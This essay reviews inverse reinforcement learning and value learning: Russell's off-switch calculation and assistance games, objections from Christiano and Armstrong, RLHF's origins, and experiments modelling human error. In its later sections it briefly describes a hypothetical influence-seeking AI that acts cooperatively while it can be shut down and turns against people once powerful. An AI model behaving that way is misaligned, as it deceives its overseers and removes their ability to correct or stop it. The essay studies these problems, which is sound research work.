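Russell's main argument for the second principle is a small calculation. A robot assistant can book a hotel for a woman called Harriet. It estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can also tell her the plan and let her switch it off. There is a 40% chance that she would dislike the hotel and switch the robot off, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she would let it continue, which is worth 30 on average. Leaving the decision to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is better than booking at once.

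Russell proves the general case in a note. If Harriet always decides correctly, she rules out the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so waiting for her decision is worth at least as much as acting at once. They are worth the same only if the robot is already sure that she won't dislike the plan.

He then allows her to make mistakes, and finds that the robot should defer less to someone who often acts against her own interests. An autonomous car should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the motorway. The hotel figures show how much depends on this. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth. A wrong answer blocks the good hotels and lets through the bad ones, which come up 40% of the time and are worth −20 on average, so they contribute −8. Waiting is then worth

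18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e,

which is more than 10 only if e is below about 31%.

To make the comparison, the robot needs a figure for e. It can't get one from Harriet's answers alone, because it would also have to know which hotels she would really like. Christiano and Armstrong described this difficulty, and it also arises in the argument for letting people keep control. A robot that overestimated Harriet's mistakes would overrule her when it shouldn't.

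Russell's other worked example is an assistance game, in which Harriet knows what she wants and the robot has to find out. The values she places on one paperclip and one staple always add up to $1. She makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With the robot watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00, to teach it that she has only a slight preference. If she made two staples, the robot would make 90 more, giving her 92 staples worth $50.60. Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth $51.00. She makes one of each if paperclips are worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents to her, since 92 items at 55.4 cents each are worth about $51.

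An IRL system that assumed Harriet was working alone would conclude that she valued the two items exactly equally. Russell's game corrects this fault in ordinary IRL, which treats a person who is teaching as if nobody were watching. But the robot interprets Harriet correctly only because she plays her part correctly. Russell acknowledges this, and compares assuming that a human is rational to an engineer's assuming that a beam is perfectly rigid. He says the assumption about humans is probably much worse, because people are not even close to rational. His results still hold if Harriet's behaviour is somewhat random, but he says it is far from clear what happens with the complexities of real people.

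### What Russell counts in favour of IRL

Russell traces inverse reinforcement learning to a 1997 discussion with two biologists about how to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. Reinforcement learning would have produced the movement from a reward, but nobody knew what reward the flies and cockroaches were pursuing. On a walk to the supermarket, Russell noticed that the slope and the uneven paving were changing his gait. He realised that the group already had the insects' behaviour and needed a method for finding the reward behind it.

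His most striking example of the method is Pieter Abbeel's research on model helicopters. Copying an expert pilot's controls fails because conditions are never quite the same twice. Abbeel's system instead learned the path the pilot was trying to fly, then flew it better than the pilot could, because people react more slowly and constantly make and correct small mistakes.

The helicopter system outperformed the pilot it learned from, but this doesn't refute Christiano's argument that outperforming people requires a model of their mistakes. The system modelled the pilot's errors as small departures from an intended path, which is roughly right for an expert at a well-defined manoeuvre. Christiano had exempted such cases from his argument. Russell also mentions formal guarantees that IRL can learn enough to do as well as the person it observes, which Christiano had never disputed.

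Russell is also optimistic because there is so much evidence about human preferences. Almost everything people have written, filmed or broadcast is about people doing things and other people being upset about it. Even Sumerian records of copper traded for barley reveal something about preferences, as does the way people arrange their homes, with vases in the middle of the table where they are less likely to fall. This is a good answer to the worry that a machine would have too little to learn from, but the problem Christiano raises remains even with unlimited records.

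Russell sometimes makes inferring what people want from their behaviour look easier than his own analysis allows. In one example, an official takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. Russell writes that a machine watching him would learn that he wants his children to succeed and would find harmless ways to help, rather than learning to take bribes. Most readers would probably interpret the official the same way, but they would use what they already know about parents and money to decide which part of his behaviour is the end and which is the means.

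### Why people's mistakes are harder

Russell takes up irrationality in a later chapter. When Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo at Go, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. A machine that assumed he was rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. To infer correctly that he wanted to win but couldn't calculate the right move, it would have to know something about how people think. Russell calls this "a very serious research problem" for AI, psychology and neuroscience.

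People can infer what others want partly because they can use their own minds as a model of someone else's. A child can reason that if she wanted something she would do what her mother is doing, so her mother must want it too. Machines do not have this advantage, and Russell thinks it unlikely that they will soon have a complete model of human cognition. He recommends studying the main ways people depart from rationality and working out how to learn preferences from behaviour that shows each of them. A review of the book, *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, summarises this as accounting for irrationality "through our scientific knowledge".

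One departure from perfect rationality is that people never choose among all possible actions. Someone writing a sentence thinks about how to finish it, and doesn't consider burning down the house for the insurance. To interpret what she does, a machine has to identify which activity she is engaged in and how it serves her longer-term aims. Emotion is another departure. If Harriet slaps a ten-year-old in anger and regrets it at once, the machine should usually attribute the slap to lost self-control, not a taste for cruelty. But if she loses her temper over a child's homework, her anger suggests how much she wants the child to do well. Russell hopes rudimentary models of emotion will be enough to avoid the worst errors, a much more modest aim than recovering a complete utility function.

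Russell also doubts that people always have a settled preference to recover. He has deliberately never tasted durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage, so he has a preference that he doesn't yet know but could discover. Daniel Kahneman's experiments give a deeper reason for doubt. Subjects held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and on another occasion for 60 seconds followed by 30 more in water one degree warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer session, although it added pain to the shorter one. Kahneman concluded that the self that remembers and chooses has different preferences from the self that has the experience. If he is right, a machine that learns from people's choices learns only the preferences of the remembering self.

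Russell's discussion of envy contains an example very close to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, though he does not present it as one. He observes that it is hard to tell an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him from an Alice who cares a little and feels no envy. In a note he gives a simple formula for Alice's utility. Leaving out pride, it is

U = (1 + E) × Alice's well-being + (C − E) × Bob's well-being,

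where C measures how much she cares about Bob and E how much she envies him. Take a first Alice with C = 0.3 and E = 0, who weighs her own well-being at 1 and Bob's at 0.3. A second Alice with C = 0.69 and E = 0.3 has weights of 1.3 and 0.39. These are the first Alice's weights multiplied by 1.3, so the two rank every possible outcome in the same order.

Russell considers having machines give little or no weight to envy. A machine that gave it no weight would have to count Bob's well-being at 0.3 for the first Alice and 0.69 for the second. But both would make the same choices between outcomes, so those choices could not show which Alice the machine was serving. Russell calls his formula oversimplified and notes that people actually envy visible things such as status and possessions, which might help tell the two Alices apart. Even so, in his example, as in the theorem, the same choices fit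 two accounts of what a person wants and what interferes with it.

### When the machine has finished learning

The same review of the book raises a worry, also listed by Shah, that a machine loses its reason to defer once it has nothing left to learn. The review calls this fully updated deference. Russell had considered whether his robot would eventually stop deferring, and answered "yes and yes". In the good case, the robot starts by giving some probability to Harriet's true preferences. It then becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain, and she never has a reason to switch it off.

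In the bad case, the robot ruled out her true preferences from the start. Suppose it is certain that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when the real figure is 12. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. If paperclips were worth 25 cents and staples 75, refusing would have cost her 25 cents. If they were worth 30 and 70, it would have cost her 50. The robot assumes that large mistakes are much rarer than small ones, so each refusal moves its estimate towards 25 cents, where her mistake would be smallest. Eventually it becomes certain of a false value and behaves like a machine with a fixed objective.

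This is Steinhardt's warning about model misspecification, explained to general readers with a worked example. Russell recommends giving some probability to every logically possible preference. He admits this isn't always simple, since Harriet might value paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents on weekends, in which case she has no single price for them.

The remedy also deals only with uncertainty about preferences. A machine could allow for every possible strength of preference for cake or fruit and still misread the diner at the dessert trolley if it had ruled out the possibility that she was tempted. Designers would need to allow for different kinds of mistakes too, but allowing for every possible kind brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

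Russell therefore gives readers most of the material for the case against ambitious value learning, but without its main sources. In the notes to the chapters that develop and complicate his proposal, he cites *Embedded Agency*, one of the Forum's other launch sequences, and a 2019 paper led by Shah on inferring preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. He does not cite the *Value Learning* series or Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in those notes. He does mention Armstrong in connection with a news story about robots that keep people in coffins on heroin drips, which was Armstrong's example of maximising the wrong thing.

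### Russell's reply to Armstrong

Lucas Perry, the podcast's host, had interviewed Armstrong shortly before and put Armstrong's argument to Russell. Russell agreed that people are not perfectly rational but denied that it was fundamentally impossible to recover information about their preferences from what they do. His example was the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who celebrated when he won and was angry with himself when he lost. Logically, Kasparov might have wanted to lose every game but been so irrational that he kept playing the best moves and showed the opposite of what he felt. Russell recognised this as an old idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who called it radical interpretation.

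Russell thinks such reversals make the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigned every time he could give checkmate in one move, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Where the right choice is obvious, we can assume that people want what they choose. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. Russell calls this assumption "minimal rationality" and proposes starting with easy choices and working towards harder ones.

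When Perry mentioned the paper, Russell said he knew it. He thought he and Armstrong didn't radically disagree and might differ mainly in emphasis. Radical interpretation did not worry him, because people infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time.

He was right that the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Minimal rationality is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had asked for. Russell's argument about the meaning of "preference" is a fairly strong reason to accept it, because the argument rules out the reversed Kasparov and anyone supposed to dislike whatever they choose.

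It doesn't go as far as Russell needs, though. The diner's choice between two desserts in front of her is about as obvious as the choice between money and coal. She usually takes the cake, so assuming minimal rationality leads to the wrong conclusion about what is good for her. Russell could reply that she suffers from weakness of will, which he mentions in the same interview, but the machine would need a way to recognise it. Easy choices are also the ones where people least need a very capable machine's help. Russell says in the book that it isn't obvious how to extend methods for simple choices to choices between future lives.

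### Ord and Christian

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, comes closer to the essays' conclusion. Nautilus published an extract from its discussion of AI as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute where Armstrong worked, explains that designers can either write an agent's reward function themselves or have the agent learn it. He thinks neither method scales up easily to human values, because they are too complex and subtle to write down and researchers are "not yet close" to inferring them in full from behaviour.

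The words "not yet" matter because they are compatible with steady progress towards a solution, as is Ord's report that researchers have a long way to go. A reader of the extract would learn that the problem is unsolved, but not why it might remain unsolved even with more data.

Ord adds a difficulty that the essays about a single person set aside. Even if designers could infer one person's values completely, they would still have to account for many people whose values differ and change, and who are unsure what they value. He expects any attempt in the near future to produce a flawed copy of human values. The flaws might be mostly harmless in a weak system, but they would matter more as systems gained more power to change the world. He compares the results to fictional utopias that go wrong, such as *Brave New World*, and counts even these among the better outcomes, because in these cases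 the developers would have been trying to get human values right.

Ord's book and Russell's are not fully independent. Russell credits Ord in his notes with comments on a draft of *Human Compatible*, and Ord cites a survey of researchers' views on Russell's argument as evidence that the risk is serious.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) spends more time on the research itself. The last three chapters before the conclusion cover imitation, inference and uncertainty. The inference chapter follows IRL from Russell's walk to the supermarket, through the helicopters, to later work on learning from human comparisons. This order makes the methods look like a series of improvements, and the uncertainty chapter then explains why a machine should not be too sure of what it has learned. Christian, a science writer, presents IRL as part of the history of a working research programme,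 so readers have little reason to think that the field had tried it and given it up.

### Textbooks

Russell reached students through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he writes with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 schools have adopted it, according to its website. The fourth edition (2020) criticises the standard model in its opening chapter, covers IRL in the chapter on reinforcement learning, and presents assistance games in the chapter on decisions involving several agents. Students therefore encounter these ideas among the subject's established techniques.

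Two later textbooks devoted to safety give value inference less prominence. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) discusses what people's choices reveal about their preferences in a chapter on machine ethics. The chapter compares these preferences with what people say they want and what they would want if they were better informed, a question for economists and philosophers as much as for engineers. The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, has one chapter on specifying what a system should do and another on systems that learn a different goal from the one intended.

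The books that deal with IRL at any length are more favourable to it than the safety courses were. Russell proposes to build on it, Christian presents its history as one of progress, and Russell and Norvig teach it as a technique. Ord's book is the exception among those of 2019 and 2020, but he rejects only the idea that IRL is nearly good enough. The courses never taught that IRL was useless, but by late 2022 their required reading included the main objection to it and no longer covered the method itself.

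### Two kinds of pessimism

Recent popular writing is often much gloomier than Russell. The best-known example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its central argument is about training, so its pessimism doesn't show that the case against value inference reached the public. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, and that a system grown this way will not end up wanting what its developers trained it to want.

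Someone can believe this and still think that human values are easy to infer. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* distinguishes outer alignment, which concerns the choice of training objective, from inner alignment, which means that the trained system pursues that objective. Training rewards good behaviour on the cases it includes, but a system with some other goal can behave just as well on those cases. Shah's example is a system that seeks influence. It would do what people wanted while they could still shut it down, and might turn against them once it had enough power.

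The diner can illustrate both problems. Suppose a robot's designers somehow know that she values fruit at 1 and cake at 0, and reward it accordingly. At every meal during training, the fruit happens to be in a green bowl. A robot that learned to fetch the green bowl would get full reward in training, but it would serve her cake if someone put cake in the bowl, even though the designers knew her values perfectly. Now suppose the robot adopts exactly the goal it is trained on, but the designers wrongly inferred from her visits to the trolley that she prefers cake. The robot will serve her cake every time.

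In both problems, the same behaviour fits several goals. The designers could move the fruit to another bowl and see what the robot does, or try to examine how it represents its goal, but watching the diner at more meals would not settle what she values.

Evolution plays a different role in each argument. Christiano had worried that a machine might mistake reproductive success for what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as a precedent for training. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. They argue that a trained machine would likewise end up with a goal nobody chose.

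The second worry is a bigger problem for Russell's proposal than the first. He partly answers the problem of irrational people, but his first principle assumes that designers can build a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a correct theory of how to learn those preferences would not produce such a machine.

### What readership can show

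In 2019 and 2020, Russell and Christian explained the alignment problem to outsiders largely as a matter of finding out what people want, with IRL as a promising part of the answer. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were explaining it in terms of machines that acquire unintended goals. Readers would not have learned from either account that the field had examined ambitious value learning and set it aside.

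Sales and adoption figures are much weaker evidence of what people came to believe. A university that adopts Russell and Norvig's textbook may want it for search, logic and probability. Assistance games take up a few of its more than a thousand pages, and a lecturer can skip them. People who buy a popular book may not read it, or may read it and disagree. Several of these writers had an audience before they wrote their books, so their readers may have agreed with them already.

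The survey that Ord cites is closer to the right sort of evidence because it recorded researchers' opinions. In 2016, 70% of the leading AI researchers who responded agreed with Russell's broad argument that advanced AI with misaligned values might be dangerous. The survey came three years before *Human Compatible*, so the book cannot have persuaded them. The question was also about the danger, so a respondent could agree that it was real while expecting IRL to remove it.

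## The taught explanation compared with the research record on inverse reinforcement learning

By late 2022, someone who took AGI Safety Fundamentals and read the course notes would have learned one reason why the field had moved on from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): people's behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as their values, and nobody can work out the values without an accurate model of the mistakes, which nobody has. The course did not present this argument as history, but readers could easily assume that the best-known argument against a method is also the reason people stopped using it.

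Other explanations fit the same facts, and each could be partly true. People can't demonstrate many of the tasks they want machines to do, so for those tasks IRL has no demonstrations to learn from. Comparing two outputs may take less of a person's time than producing one, and comparisons worked well with deep learning. It's also possible that researchers outside the AI safety community never set IRL aside, in which case there is less to explain.

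### The reasons researchers gave in 2017 and 2018

The form of RLHF that the courses taught comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Christiano, the first author, had argued in 2015 that a machine can't improve on people without a model of their mistakes. If that argument lay behind the move to preference learning, one would expect to find it in this paper.

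The paper gives a different reason. A system with demonstrations of a task could use IRL to extract a reward function, or simply copy the behaviour. But neither approach applies directly to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can only recognise good behaviour. They also wanted it to work with untrained users, scale to large problems, and need little of anyone's time.

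Their system shows a person two short video clips of its behaviour and asks which is better. One neural network learns a reward function that predicts the answers. Another uses reinforcement learning to score well on that function, producing new clips to compare as it learns. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in that robot's body, and it is unclear how to write a reward function for one, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

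The backflip is also a partial answer to Christiano's earlier essay. The robot did something its teachers could not do, and training it required only a crude model of their mistakes, because they were much better at judging backflips than at performing them.

That crude model is the noisy rationality of IRL, applied to a person's choice between two clips, based on their total rewards, instead of to the person's actions. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people slip at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer is. Under this model, a person chooses a vastly better clip only 95% of the time (90% plus half of the random 10%). The model doesn't account for someone who is consistently wrong in one direction. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, uses a similar model of the teacher and warns that failing to account for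 the teacher's particular biases could lead to poor inferences.

This is a problem for the taught explanation. If lacking an accurate model of human error had been enough to rule out IRL, it should have ruled out preference learning too. A defender could plausibly reply that people judge better than they act, so a wrong model of their judgements does less harm. But that would mean preference learning won because it used better evidence, which is close to the explanation that people can't demonstrate what they want.

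*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, written mostly at DeepMind, gives the taught explanation more support. It appeared in November 2018, the same month Shah reposted the essays against ambitious value learning. Leike and colleagues name two shortcomings of IRL, one of which is that behaviour alone does not determine the reward. They note that a machine could identify a fully rational person's reward if it could choose a series of tasks for her, and that researchers had relaxed the assumption of rationality somewhat. For the fully general case, they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

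IRL's other shortcoming is that it assumes a person pursues what she wants directly, even when this is a slow way to communicate it. It is much easier to tell a machine that you want coffee every morning at eight than to make coffee at eight for several days while the machine watches. This objection would hold even if people never made mistakes.

Most of the advantages Leike and colleagues claim for reward modelling are also about performance and effort. To demonstrate a good game of Go, a person has to know which moves lead to a win, but to judge a game she only has to see who won. The machine can then work out which moves mattered. Systems that copy demonstrations don't usually become much better than people, and the demonstrations have to come from experts. The agenda therefore assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge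 exceptions, such as yes-or-no answers, which can be as hard to check as to find, although explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

The developers of preference learning also set a more modest goal than ambitious value learning. They wanted a user to be able to communicate her intentions for the task at hand, and they said they were not trying to learn everything she cares about. Preference learning looks more practical than the IRL of Shah's series partly because its developers were trying to do less with it.

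Neither Leike and colleagues nor Christiano and colleagues saw a sharp break between IRL and reward modelling. The former describe IRL as reward modelling in which the feedback is behaviour. The latter say their method could be seen as cooperative IRL in which the person may only state preferences. Leike and colleagues did criticise cooperative IRL for replacing the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying the machine's initial beliefs about it. The formal model also has the person know her own reward function, and a real person who knew it could simply give it to the machine. But Leike and colleagues kept the central idea of cooperative IRL, that the machine should pursue a reward it cannot observe and that the main challenge is to communicate that reward efficiently.

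### What the comparisons cost

Reinforcement learning systems in 2017 needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to score. Christiano and colleagues trained a system using human feedback on less than 1% of its experience. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took between 35 minutes and an hour.

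Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the system beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, and concluded that reducing the amount of feedback further would bring diminishing returns.

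*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes preference learning as a search for the same hidden reward function as IRL, and says that the approach "drastically reduces human effort". This is plausible, but the 2017 experiments did not test it, because they compared human feedback with artificial feedback and with the true reward, not with an IRL system given the same number of hours of demonstrations. They show that comparisons took little human effort, but not that demonstrations would have taken more effort to achieve the same result.

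Comparisons could also be collected throughout training, which worked better than collecting them all at the start because the feedback covered what the agent was currently doing. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start, the learned reward captured only part of what the task required. In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The feedback in these tests was artificial, calculated from the game's own rewards. An IRL system that learns from a fixed record of human behaviour gets no feedback on what it is currently doing. With human raters, feedback during training should also reduce the danger that Steinhardt described, as long as people can see that the result is bad.

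### Experiments that allowed for human error

Three experiments between 2015 and 2019 had some success in modelling human irrationality, which would be surprising if the need for an accurate model of it was what stopped IRL. Each success depended on information that did not come from the behaviour being interpreted.

#### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two kinds of human error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values them at $100 and $55, so she takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, she values the same two rewards at 100/31 = $3.23 and 110/32 = $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger one and later changes her mind.

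In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop, and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program models many possible people with different tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and tendencies to make random errors. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them most plausibly walked the observed route.

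Evans and colleagues also gave the program data on three trips by one person, who went to a doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. The program assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random error. The diner who prefers fruit but gives in to the dessert trolley is a similar case.

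Nobody can check the true preferences of an imaginary person, so Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen her choose the café on earlier trips. They rated temptation as the best explanation both for giving in at the doughnut shop and for the long detour. In another, people without this background wrote their own explanations, 31 for one route and 40 for the other. They favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The program ranked the same three explanations highest.

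Of the 50 people who judged the three trips, 54% said that the walker preferred the café, close to the program's 59%. The reported margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. (For 50 independent answers, the usual 95% margin would be about 14 points.) The result is better evidence against the simpler theory that people assume whatever someone chooses most often is what she values most. Under that theory, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts.

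The program did well because its designers had designed it to account for temptation. Evans and colleagues recognised that human judgement was a limited standard, and called for other ways to evaluate such programs and for more realistic tests.

#### Mistaken ideas about how things work

A driver who skids on ice probably doesn't want to skid. She is steering sensibly for the dry road she thinks she is on. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) built a system to infer mistaken beliefs of this kind. It uses a person's actions on tasks with known goals to infer which beliefs about the world would make those actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to interpret her actions when the goal is unknown.

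The method works mainly because the person's goals are known. Reddy and colleagues found that learning the right beliefs without known goals was usually too difficult. A single known task was not enough either, because the system could explain anything a person did by supposing she thought every button would take her straight to the target. Having her aim at several different targets rules out that explanation.

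Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on a simulated user in a seven-by-seven grid whose controls did not do what the user believed. Pressing "left", for example, might move the user down. Standard IRL inferred the wrong rewards, but the same method recovered accurate ones when given a learned model of the user's beliefs. Learning the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues saw this as consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

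They also ran a trial in which 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between players to cancel out the effect of practice. The system inferred that people were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did, and replaced each command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

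This is good evidence that a machine can find a mistake that real people make and help them without copying it, but weaker evidence about inferring values. The system only had to find out where the players expected each command to take them, not what they wanted in general, and it had learned their mistaken beliefs from rounds in which it knew the goal. The models of people's beliefs were also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the more complex tasks.

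#### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's mistakes instead of specifying them in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, the rule that turns a person's values into actions, and used it to infer rewards from actions. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this can't work without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tested two. In one version, the system saw 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other, it knew no rewards but started with a planner that imitated a perfect one, then adjusted both the planner and the rewards. Both versions also assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks.

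The demonstrators were simulated. One planned perfectly, and five had particular biases: two kinds of hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each of these six also had a version that made random errors. They moved through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues measured what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. The table averages their results separately for demonstrators with and without random errors.

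| How the system interpreted the demonstrator | No random errors | Random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learned the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that began near perfect planning and learned both | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
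| The same, without the starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fixed exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was "dwarfed" by the inaccuracy of planning with a neural network. They based this on the perfect demonstrator, from whom an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward. The exact planner also did better with every biased demonstrator who made no random errors. When demonstrators did make random errors, it recovered less than half of the reward on average, and learning did far better. The published results do not include an exact planner that allowed for random errors, which would have been the fairest comparison. The results are therefore somewhat more encouraging for learning than the paper's summary suggests.

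Larks had wondered why the method worked at all. The table suggests that, when no rewards are known, the system recovers almost nothing unless it starts by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. It can then learn some of the ways in which they are not.

The same experiments support Christiano's claim that predictive accuracy can't separate values from mistakes. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each system predicted a demonstrator's moves after they rearranged the walls of a maze. For the perfect demonstrator, the system without a starting point predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, more than any other, although its inferred rewards were nearly useless. The exact planner inferred the best rewards but predicted only 25.7%. Choosing between these systems by predictive accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that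 a system modeled the demonstrator badly, though, because several moves are often equally good in these mazes.

None of the three experiments inferred real people's actual values. Reddy's group and Shah's group both cited the impossibility argument, then looked for the extra assumptions that would make IRL work, as Armstrong and Mindermann had recommended.

For inferring what a person wants, knowing how she errs matters more than whether she does, and her mistakes can even help. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards was larger, so her path would not reveal which one she preferred. An optimist would risk the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer who knew about her optimism could learn her preference from her path.

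### IRL and assistance games in 2025

Researchers were still publishing on IRL in 2025, including for language models. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey from the University of Cambridge, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat text generation as a series of decisions. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and the new state is the text with that piece added. After "The color of the sky", a model might choose "is" and then "blue". Everything in this description is known except the reward, because nothing in the process marks a response as good. Developers have to learn the reward from data, which Sun and van der Schaar present as an IRL problem.

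Whether this counts as a revival of IRL depends on what the name covers. Sun and van der Schaar list IRL and preference-based reinforcement learning as separate problems. In both, the system has to learn a reward it isn't given, but IRL uses examples of behaviour and preference-based learning uses comparisons. Their survey places RLHF under preference-based learning, but reviews work on aligning language models as a whole from the perspective of IRL. If IRL means inferring a reward from human evidence of any kind, it became part of how companies train their best-known products, but it has a smaller role in that work if the term covers only inference from behaviour.

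The survey also shows how far this research is from ambitious value learning. Sun and van der Schaar use "alignment" to mean training a language model to gain specific capabilities. At the outset, they list missing rewards, the amount of computing required, and the lack of any algorithm that suits every task as the three main challenges in extending reinforcement learning to more language tasks, but they don't list human irrationality.

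Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have also continued to infer goals from actions. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models an observer who watches someone act and infers her goal and beliefs. The calculation is close to the one Steinhardt and Evans described, but covers every combination of goal and starting situation. It is manageable because the program chooses from a short list of goals and assumes the person knows her surroundings perfectly, which removes one source of human error.

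Progress on assistance games has been more striking. Russell's example in *Human Compatible* gave a person three choices about paperclips and staples. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft in which an assistant helps someone build a structure without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the person has. Their method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards, so the assistant can plan while still unsure of the goal. It did better than standard reinforcement learning and imitation. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

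*AssistanceZero* makes real progress on the heavy computation that Shah warned about in 2020. It still needs a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe accurate modelling of users as one of the main obstacles to larger assistance games. Its goal of helping to construct a Minecraft building is also narrow, and a player can see immediately when the assistant misplaces a block.

### Do language models undercut the pessimism?

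Matthew Barnett (2023) reopened the question in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a LessWrong essay. He argued that older warnings about AI had described a major difficulty in producing a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones roughly as people would. He said that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could already do this about as well as most people in ordinary cases, and that anyone could ask it for these judgments. Barnett thought writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should therefore conclude that this part of the problem was easier than they had suggested.

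Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that they had always expected a very capable AI to understand what people want, but worried that it would not care. Barnett accepted that they had not predicted a failure of understanding, but said his point was about whether people could obtain a usable description of human values before building such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares maintained their position in their 2025 book, which is mainly about the goals that training produces.

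The idea that capable systems might make values easier to specify predates 2023. In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that alignment might be easier for systems that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, because people could then explain what they wanted in those terms. They also warned that systems that don't generalise as humans do might solve tasks in surprising and unwanted ways.

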